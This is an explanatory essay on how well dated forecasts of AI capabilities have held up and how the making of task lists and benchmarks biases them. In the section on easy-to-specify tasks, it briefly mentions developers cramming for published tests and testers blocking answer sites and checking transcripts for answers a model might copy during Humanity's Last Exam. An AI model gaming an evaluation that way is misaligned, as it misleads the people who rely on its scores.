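Some people have attached years or probabilities to their lists, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events. Without a deadline, a prediction such as that robots will unload dishwashers before they shop in supermarkets could stay unsettled for decades. The biggest errors in the dated forecasts were in mathematics, where AI reached some milestones more than 20 years before most researchers expected.

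### What researchers expected

In March 2016 Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts' surveys, asked readers of the group's blog for tasks that AI couldn't do yet but might manage before it surpassed people at everything. In *Concrete AI tasks bleg*, Grace (2016) requested some tasks that were nearly within reach and others that were very hard. She preferred tasks close to existing research projects because they are easier to think about. A five-kilometre race for robots qualified, but an interpretive dance contest would have needed too broad a mixture of skills.

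The wording of some tasks changed before the survey went out. Grace's draft task on theorems required results publishable in mathematics journals. The final version, in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), requires results publishable in top journals and also requires the machine to come up with the theorems. Coming up with the theorems is the part of the task still in doubt.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported forecasts for 32 tasks. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each person saw only some of the tasks, so each task's date comes from 24 to 52 people. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. The 2023 version had 39 tasks and about 250 estimates for each. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions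 a fourth survey, from 2024, whose results it still described as "coming soon" in October 2025.

The table gives the year by which the respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each task becoming feasible. The Millennium Prize forecast comes from the 2023 survey and the others from 2016.

| Task | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Done by 2023 |
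| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2022 | Late: robots fold well but slowly |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Apparently late: nobody seems to have shown it |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Done, probably two or three years early |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest | 2050 | Very probably done, more than 20 years early |
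| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems for top journals | 2060 | AI can do the proving, but not clearly the thinking up |

The survey's date for laundry is four years earlier than the one on the Wellesley slides, and robots are still too slow to meet the standard.

The Millennium Prize forecast was off by much more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 researchers thought it would take 27 years before a machine given a list of famous unsolved problems could solve one without more human input. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof less than three years later. Even if the rumours of a human breakthrough helped OpenAI decide when to try, they can't explain an error of 24 years.

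The surveys' definition of "feasible" makes this error slightly bigger. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so this milestone must have become feasible some time before September. The definition also makes forecasts that look too early hard to disprove. Someone who thinks robots could already assemble any LEGO set can say that no well-resourced laboratory has tried. Another survey of researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked instead when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check.

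Researchers revised most of their dates only slightly after ChatGPT appeared. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks included in both and later for the other 11, with an average change of one year. But the forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. The respondents evidently became much more optimistic about AI in general but only slightly more optimistic about particular tasks.

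### How far the wording moves the answer

Half the respondents gave the year by which a task would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The two questions are equivalent ways to get a forecast, but people answer them differently. In 2016 the typical respondent to the first question thought AI had a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song within ten years, while the typical respondent to the second put the chance at 27.5%.

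The 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years if the question asked for a date, and in 34 years if it asked for a probability. Grace and her colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

The gap is even larger when the question is about jobs. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. A machine that did every task better than people should be able to do every job, so the dates ought to be close. People who answered the question about jobs had first considered four particular occupations, including surgeon, and Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking about details may have made automation seem further off. They also suggest that these respondents may have pictured more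 physical work, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines.

The answers also depend on who responds. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. A forecast such as 5.6 years for laundry is therefore much less precise than it looks. The choice of question or respondents could explain an error of three or four years, but an error of more than 20 years is harder to explain that way.

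### Scoring a forecast

One way to judge forecasts that give probabilities is to check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many tasks a 70% chance of being done by AI by a certain date, AI should do about 70% of them by then. A single miss doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, since about three in ten such forecasts should fail.

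Levermore (2023) judged which of the 32 tasks forecast in 2016 AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. He counted ten, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. The table sorts his verdicts by the chance the researchers gave each task.

| Chance given in 2016 | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

This is quite good calibration. Three successes out of seven is a little low for tasks with at least an even chance, but one more would have put the result in the right range.

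Calibration alone is too easy a test, because a forecaster can pass it without knowing which tasks will succeed. Anyone who had given all 32 tasks a 31% chance would have been perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also measures how well forecasters tell the likely tasks from the unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. For a forecast of 70%, the squared difference is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

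The 2016 researchers scored 0.21. Levermore found that they would have done worse if all their dates had been either 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer, which suggests that they judged the overall pace about right up to early 2023.

They were worse at judging which tasks would come first. Levermore thought they had some skill at this, because randomly swapping their forecasts between tasks gave a worse score, 0.31. But giving every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, hardly worse than the experts. Levermore also rounded the experts' probabilities down, which probably made their score worse. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he treated it as 10% after five and a half years.

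The score also depends on a few debatable verdicts. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published Levermore's analysis, noted that he had changed his mind about two tasks, playing the computer game StarCraft and explaining a program's moves, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks and pass plagiarism detectors, though ChatGPT had been out for three months. If he had judged that it could, the score would have been about 0.24, nearly as bad as answering 50% for every task.

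Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. AI had done none of the three tasks that needed a robot: folding laundry, running the race and assembling LEGO.

Other forecasts about AI have had similar scores. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* gives 0.207 for the combined predictions that users of the forecasting site Metaculus made on yes-or-no questions about AI. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself 0.22. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worst where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a field was "hot". These scores don't show who forecasts best, because some sets of questions are harder than others.

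### The panel question

Asking forecasters to name a task that AI will definitely not manage soon is a different test, because they can choose the safest example. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, describes trying this at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI would not achieve in the next two years.

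After a silence, two of the panellists answered, rather tentatively. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Programs were getting 50% to 60% of these questions right, and the second panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years.

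Both predictions seem to have held. A few months after the panel, a new result on Winograd schemas reached about 70%. Language models passed the panellist's limit in the second half of 2019, within about a year after the deadline. The prediction about dishes was much safer, since robots have still not clearly met that standard more than nine years later.

Yudkowsky focused more on the panel's silence. He argued that anyone who could rule out human-level AI for decades should easily be able to name a much easier task that would remain impossible for two years, and concluded that the panel's confidence did not come from a worked-out model of progress. But the silence has other explanations. People are wary of giving a famous audience a quotable prediction, and Yudkowsky joked that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might have his company do whatever they named.

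The two correct answers are also weak evidence that the panel could forecast well, because they came from the only two people willing to reply, who could choose any task. The answers do show that the experts were better at ruling out tasks for a robot's hands than tasks involving language.

### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022 the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought extremely dangerous AI might be only a few years away. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* gives the terms (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI). They bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. They also offered a bet with a 2030 deadline that required the other side to risk three times as much as they did. They took one opponent for each bet.

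| Milestone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Unclear: averages are higher, but the rule covers each subject separately |
| A training run with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion worth of computing | Unclear: developers rarely publish the cost of a single run |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Yes, since 2024 |
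| Over 80% at the first try on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Unclear: researchers have mostly moved on to other tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, since July 2025 |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown under the bet's rules |

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose their bet if AI reached two milestones, which it had done by July 2025, about five months before the deadline. Both had already conceded, Barnett in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, though they could have held out for at least another year.

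Barnett conceded because he had looked more closely at the milestones and decided he was very likely to lose. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult set of competition problems. After a new model did unexpectedly well on it in 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that about 80% were routine. The low scores he had seen, around 7%, came from a version of GPT-2, which was already small and old. He now thought that the benchmark was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

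He found similar faults in most of the other milestones. MMLU questions have four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%. The tests in APPS sometimes accepted incorrect programs. If the computing used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, it would pass the bet's limit in time. Many people drive more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the standard for Tesla was lower than he had intended. He had chosen each milestone for how hard it sounded, without checking the trend or the test itself.

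The dishwashing robot was the only milestone on which he still thought they had been right. It also has one of the clearest resolution criteria on any of these lists. The robot has to wash the dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, in less than 120% of the time a person takes. Figure's robot is too slow to meet this limit. Errors that could break a dish must occur in fewer than 1% of full tests, and a qualifying robot can't follow a plan pre-programmed for one arrangement of dishes. A video counts only if it comes with the failure rate and lets viewers work out the time for at least ten dishes.

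Tesla's milestone is hard to settle for a different reason. The statistics must come from Tesla and include mistakes that drivers prevented by stepping in, so the company could keep the question open forever by not publishing those statistics.

Several readers objected that the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to answer, which was that there was more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Someone could believe that and still refuse an even bet on these milestones, because an even bet is worth taking only if you think you have more than a 50% chance of winning. One reader pointed out that an AI might become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. Barnett himself didn't think that reaching the benchmark scores would mean AI was close to human level. When he first realized he might lose, he brought his forecast for human-level AI forward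 by only a few years.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they explain that these tasks could depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and that Brundage knew less about robotics. They wanted four tasks that an ordinary adult could do, two for experts and four for the most accomplished people.

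If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A bettor who cared only about the money would need to be 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men have promised to donate those amounts whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charity.

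A panel of judges will decide. They can count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it, provided it would require no more than about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The same AI system doesn't have to do every task, but ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count. Until the judges rule, any verdict is provisional, including those below.

| Task | Human standard | Provisional position, December 2026 |
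|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
| Do the same for a new novel | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Often, but false statements persist |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Not shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Often, but not reliably |
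| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Unclear, because "bug-free" is strict |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Top of the field | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Top of the field | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Top of the field | Arguable, if mathematics counts |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Top of the field | Likely |

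Some of the human standards are odd. Marcus and Brundage specify an obituary of New York Times length and quality, which most adults could not write. The last task, converting mathematical proofs, became easier after they agreed on it, because mathematicians persuaded them to limit it to proofs that build on material already in computer-readable libraries. The AI has to convert all 20 proofs in a test correctly.

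At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him right and thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task. The mathematical results of 2026 have strengthened Brundage's position on the last two tasks in the table, but they don't affect most of the others.

Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI has to succeed at all eight of the others. With an independent 90% chance at each, it would do so only 43% of the time. The real chance could be higher, because progress on one task tends to come with progress on others. Still, Brundage needs to win several items that say "reliably" or "without", and a system that is very good at these tasks can still fail them by occasionally inventing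 a fact.

### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to list ten tasks she thought AI couldn't do yet. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year, and the other five, which are harder versions, about 20%. In August she reviewed the list with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, and published the verdicts in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

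| Task | Chance in January | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organize a birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Close, but not found |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel, a game told in text and pictures, from one paragraph | 80% | Probably done |
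| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Play Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game, at the level of a top player | 20% | Not done |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or an excellent visual novel | 20% | Not done |
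| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

If four of the first five tasks and one of the second five come true, Cotra will be perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score will not be perfect because she will have favored the wrong outcome on two tasks. Those two forecasts each add 0.8² = 0.64, and the other eight each add 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 1.6, so the average over ten tasks is 0.16. Answering 50% throughout would score 0.25.

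The August verdicts left four tasks open to argument: the party, the video, the simple visual novel and the paper. Cotra could score anywhere from 0.04 to 0.28, depending on how those four are judged. With only ten tasks, a few decisions about wording can make the same forecasts look excellent or worse than answering 50% to everything.

Cotra thought that AI could do each part of planning a child's party, from sending invitations to ordering the cake, but she had seen no example of it doing the whole job. Fable thought somebody had probably done it without publishing the result, while Sol thought AI hadn't yet managed it. People have little reason to pay for an elaborate scaffold just to plan a child's party, so the lack of an example doesn't prove much. Cotra drew a firmer conclusion about the wedding, because people would pay well for an automated planner and she expected to have heard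 of one.

People disagreed about whether the task included writing the paper or only doing the mathematics. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems in the preceding months, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper itself. She had mainly been thinking of the mathematics when she made the forecast. OpenAI's October results have since strengthened the case for counting the task as done, though mathematicians still complain about the writing.

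A task's standard can change even when it is written down. The January version of the Slay the Spire task compares AI with a top player, while the August version specifies a top player with 50 hours' practice and gives the AI about the same time to learn. The change made no difference in August because agents were still far from either standard. Using software built specially for the game, they won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher.

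Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, games were a bit ahead, and video and event planning were roughly on schedule. She noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so the list may exaggerate progress.

Five tasks are too few to test whether 80% was the right number. If each prediction had an 80% chance of coming true, at least four of the five would come true 74% of the time. If the chance was 60%, that would still happen about a third of the time. Cotra would need to make such a list every year for many years before anyone could tell whether the predictions she gives an 80% chance come true about 80% of the time.

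### Which way the errors lean

For mental tasks, people forecasting decades ahead expected progress in mathematics much too late, while predictions for the following year have more often been too early. Taylor collected predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI, including Elon Musk's prediction that it would probably be smarter than any single human. She cautioned that this was partly a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions.

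In one of those failed predictions, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance in 2024 that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A later OpenAI system produced a proof for one of these problems less than nine months after his deadline. The researchers who estimated in 2023 that this would take 27 years were off by much more, though their forecast was more cautious.

Careful short-range forecasts have been more accurate than offhand ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. She expected the leading AI companies' annualized revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. For 2026 she predicted that the best AI agents would succeed half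 the time on 24-hour software tasks, and by November they had reached 27 hours on a harder set. A forecaster can extend a trend over a year or two, but a 30-year forecast depends on guesses about methods that nobody has invented yet.

AI succeeded at several mathematics tasks earlier than forecast, but these shouldn't count as many separate forecasting errors, because the same improvements in AI reasoning made the Putnam, the Olympiad, MATH and the Millennium problem possible. Anyone who underestimated those improvements would be wrong about all four. Other mental tasks haven't come especially early. Nobody has shown an AI that writes Pulitzer-calibre books or plans a large wedding, so forecasters who generally expect mental tasks to come sooner than people think would do badly on these.

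Forecasts about physical work have more often erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon, but there are fewer examples. The 2016 researchers' forecasts for laundry and LEGO were too early, and the people who bet against dishwashing robots were right. Holson is the main exception, because robots completed most of his first set of chores much sooner than he expected. But he required only one filmed success, while the laundry and dishwashing forecasts required human speed or very few mistakes. People have probably been more overoptimistic about when robots would be fast and reliable than about when they would manage a chore at all.

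The later lists don't help much to settle this, because Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks and Cotra's list has none. The best remaining test may be the 2023 survey's task of wiring a new house, given a one-sentence instruction and the information a human electrician would get. The researchers surveyed gave it an even chance of being feasible by about 2040.

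## How does the making of a list bias it?

How quickly AI completes the tasks on a list depends partly on how people chose and worded the tasks and when they last checked the answers. A badly made list can therefore mislead even a careful forecaster. Most of the errors have a predictable direction, so a reader who knows how they arise can partly correct for them.

### Choosing tasks because AI fails them

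Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks. A tester runs the model once on each task and publishes the 500 or so failures as a list of things AI can't do. A week later, the same model passes about half the tasks on the list. Its score on those tasks has risen from 0% to about 50%, though the model hasn't changed.

This false improvement depends on how much luck is involved. If the model passes a task with probability p, the task gets onto the list with probability 1 − p. The share of the list that the model is expected to pass next time is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. If the model always passes 400 of the tasks, always fails another 400 and has an even chance at the remaining 200, the list still has about 500 entries. Only about 100 are there through bad luck, and the model passes about 50 of those on the second try, so the false improvement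 is 10 points instead of 50.

A list of this kind first makes AI look weaker than it is, and then makes its progress look faster than it is. Forecasters who extend the apparent trend will expect AI to master the remaining tasks sooner than it does.

Testers can avoid most of this by trying each task several times. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks, it would fail only about one of them ten times in a row. Testers should also run the finished list again and use that result, not zero, as the starting score. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) similarly chose its benchmarks by giving three models ten tries at each of 30 sample items, and kept those results out of the main analysis.

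A list made only of tasks AI has failed can't show AI getting worse. The Simon Fraser quiz largely avoids this problem because it also includes tasks AI could already do.

### Benchmarks built from failures

Phan, Gatti and colleagues first released Humanity's Last Exam, a large benchmark built this way, in January 2025. Contributors tested each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. According to the version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Expert reviewers then reduced these to a public set of 2,500 and a private set.

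| Model | Score | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Tested for the launch |
| o1 | 8.0% | Tested for the launch |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | Released after the questions became public |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Highest score as of 12 February 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Refused 9% of the questions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | Without tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | With web search and code |

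The makers attribute the scores above zero at launch to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. But the launch scores were all below 9%, so selection can explain only a small part of the later rise to more than 50%.

Sometimes the way testers used a model matters more than luck. BIG-bench, from 2022, is a collection of tasks that its contributors thought were beyond the language models of the time. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked 23 of them on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. When they had the model Codex write out its reasoning before answering, it beat that average on 17 of the 23.

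Building a test from failures also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose four models, including model A, answer each question, and the makers keep it only if fewer than two are right. When exactly one of the other three is right, the makers keep the question and count it against A if A is wrong, but drop it if A is right. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model can't gain from helping to select the questions if the makers then score the same answers. A newer model that wasn't used in the selection avoids this penalty, so its lead over the older ones may look larger than it is.

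The penalty does not always change the ranking. Li examined MMLU-Pro, whose makers removed questions that too many models in a panel had answered correctly. Models changed rank mainly when their scores were close to chance or when they were based on Llama 2, the family that made up half the panel. Makers can reduce the problem by leaving the panel's models out of the ranking.

Flawed questions are especially likely to survive the filter. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the others. The filter removes 776 good questions but keeps the other 194 and all 30 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 3% to 13%. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a related effect: filtering favours examples on which human annotators disagree. These questions hold scores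 down and can make the unsolved remainder of a benchmark look like a limit of AI. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's team paid people to find errors and removed those it confirmed before finalising the question set in April 2025.

Researchers also stop using tests once AI does well on them. Phan and colleagues wrote their exam because models had scored above 90% on MMLU. The tests in the news are therefore usually ones that AI still does badly on, and someone who follows only those could think AI was barely improving. Reporting the old scores next to the new ones would correct that impression.

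### Choosing tasks that are easy to specify

Whoever adds a task to a list must first decide what counts as success, so lists favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. AI tends to be better at these, as Cotra cautioned about her own ten tasks, so it can seem closer to doing people's jobs than it is.

In software, the difference might be large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on certain programming tasks that take people years or even decades. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

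Tax work is harder to specify, because an accountant has to notice what the client forgot to mention. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents a client's records and tests whether they can find such problems and produce reliable work. The best model passed 10.8% of attempts. A pass required 95% of the marks, so a less strict standard would give a higher figure. Surge AI also sells this kind of evaluation. Still, some of the models that did badly are newer versions of models that scored over 50% on Humanity's Last Exam.

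List-makers can include vaguer tasks if they accept that a person will have to judge them. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January that where a task was too expensive to test directly, she would rely on friends who understood current AI. Their judgments would be less certain than a test score, but readers learn nothing about such tasks from a list that omits them.

Publishing a well-specified task also gives developers a target. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* compares this to cramming for an exam. AI systems may therefore succeed at a published task sooner than at similar unpublished ones. List makers can check for this with private questions, and testers can block the obvious ways to cheat. When Claude Mythos Preview took Humanity's Last Exam with web search, testers blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had another model check the transcripts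 for copied answers, according to a summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

### Leaving out what nobody thinks to name

Some parts of a job never get onto a list because the people who do them hardly notice them. In *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* (Second Thoughts, evidently early 2025), Steve Newman complained that people predicting AI that could do everything a person can had not described what people do. He tried to start describing it with help from an economist, a senior employee of a leading AI laboratory, the founder of an AI agent company and several others.

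One group began with jobs, from therapist to chief executive, and asked where AI would struggle. One of their examples was planning a child's summer activities. The obvious part is finding camps with suitable dates and ages. But a parent also has to work out what the child would enjoy, coordinate with friends' families, decide which questions are worth asking, and know when to chase someone who hasn't replied. A list-maker would probably write "book summer camps" and overlook the rest.

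The group drew up a list of missing abilities from such examples, including keeping track of a complicated project, noticing when a plan has stopped working and learning on the job. Many of them thought learning and memory would be among the last problems to be solved. They knew of no benchmark for continuous learning or good judgment, which helps explain why forecasts based on benchmarks so often leave them out. Newman expected his list to have gaps and asked readers to fill them.

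Omissions usually make a job seem closer to automation than it is. Suppose someone lists 20 parts of a job and AI can do 18 of them, or 90%. If the job has 20 unlisted parts and AI can do only five of those, the true figure is 23 out of 40, or about 58%.

Lists can also omit things AI is good at, because people mostly list what people already do. No single biologist could have searched DNA databases as fast as Anthropic's agents did. A list drawn from human jobs would leave out such fast searches, and could lead readers to underestimate what AI might contribute to biology.

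The best remedy is to watch people work instead of asking them what they do. An observer who spent a week with a parent or an accountant could write down everything they did, including phone calls and changes of plan. It is simpler to test an agent on a whole job, since an agent that organizes a real wedding also has to deal with the parts nobody listed.

### Citing old failures as if they were new

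Research on AI is often out of date when it appears. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. The newest model in each had typically been out for 474 days by the time of publication. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

Journals cause only part of the delay. In articles with a known submission date, the model was typically 299 days old at submission, and publication took another 137 days. Most of these articles would have lagged even with instant peer review. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf et al., 2026) puts the average lag in medicine at about 18 months by mid-2026.

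Researchers often make this worse by wording their conclusions too broadly. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) analysed 18,574 papers and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. In the papers from early 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that an old result isn't necessarily wrong, because a newer model might fail too.

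A widely repeated claim about clocks shows how making a list biases it. In March 2025, the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers discover AI can't tell the time* reported that leading models could not reliably read a clock face or answer questions about calendar dates. Al-Sibai wrote on the website Futurism that AI "still, apparently, can't parse a clock face" and gave a success rate of 25%.

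Other testers then built ClockBench, a benchmark of 180 clock faces. In the first results, reported in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, the best model scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%. The clocks were different, so the fall from 25% doesn't mean that AI got worse. On a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the best score was 39.4%. Agarwal (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index, in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, that the best score was 50.6% by April 2026, against about 90% for people.

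That is the latest widely reported result, and it predates the strongest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so someone who says in December 2026 that AI can't tell the time is guessing. The original claim was still true in April in the sense that no model on the benchmark was reliable, but someone who repeated the 25% figure would have missed a large improvement.

The leaderboard also shows how easily a tester could pick the wrong version of a model. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which spends longer reasoning, scored 11.1%. More reasoning usually helps, so a careful tester might well have tried only GPT-5 High and reported a score about a third as high as GPT-5 Chat's.

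Old failures that stay on a list make forecasts too pessimistic, and they make progress look sudden when someone runs the test again. Old successes can mislead too. A list from October 2026 could have included freeway driving as a success for Waymo, which stopped doing it in November.

The obvious remedy is to repeat a test before citing its result, but few researchers do. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 evaluations and found only three that had clearly repeated some of the work with a newer model. Iacono doesn't think researchers need to repeat everything after each release, but they can at least report results in the past tense and name the model. If they write "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" instead of "language models score 68%", the statement won't become false when newer models score differently.

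### Changing the wording after a success

In 2019 the quiz's answer to "Converse successfully with another person for an hour" was no. Now that chatbots can do this, a sceptic might say that the real test is whether the machine understands the conversation. Once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a habit that Turing expected in 1950 and that is now called the AI effect.

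Critics say that replacing items on a list as soon as AI achieves them makes scepticism impossible to refute. If people replace every item, the list never gets shorter and AI always seems as far from human ability as before. A forecaster who relies on such a list will expect progress to come later than it does.

The sceptic can reply that the item was always a stand-in for something harder to test. Once Barnett found that the MATH problems in his bet were mostly routine, it would have been silly to keep treating a high score as a sign of dangerous AI. He handled the change well, because he still conceded the bet.

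"Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is a harder case because the task was clear, but people had never agreed on what success would mean. A mathematician commenting on Newman's essay objected to the assumption that a proof wouldn't require judgment, creativity and the ability to manage complexity. The commenter argued that a person who proved such a theorem would certainly have shown all of these, though AI might find a more mechanical method, as it had in chess. Claude has since helped to prove the hypothesis, which could mean that Claude has those qualities, that a proof requires fewer of them than the commenter thought, or that Levent Alpöge supplied them while directing the work.

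It helps to check whether someone first objected to a test before or after AI did well on it. The Nature paper on Humanity's Last Exam, which reports a best score of 25.3%, states that a high score would not by itself show that AI can do research independently. The exam's makers can fairly repeat this now that models score over 60%. The same objection would carry less weight from someone who had called the exam decisive until AI began to pass it.

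People also interpret the wording loosely in AI's favour, as Cotra did when she counted her paper-writing task as done "in spirit" because of the mathematics. She may well have meant the mathematics, but another forecaster could use the same reasoning to count almost any prediction as correct.

The fairest remedy is to grade the original item exactly as worded, explain what was wrong with it, and put the better version on a new list with a new date. Holson did this with his second list of household chores.

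### A checklist for a sound item

Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for reporting tests of AI, called VERSIO-AI, and Iacono recommends publishing "Model Facts" that include the exact version, the settings and the tools. Most task lists need less detail, but every item should have the six parts below. The example turns the quiz's dishwasher task into one that two people could bet on.

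| Part | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the tests took place | 1–14 December 2026 |
| System | The exact model or robot, and its software version | One named robot, with no updates during the tests |
| Conditions | The setting, tools, spending and human help allowed | Full loads, cutlery included, in 20 kitchens new to the robot; residents explain once where things go; no remote control |
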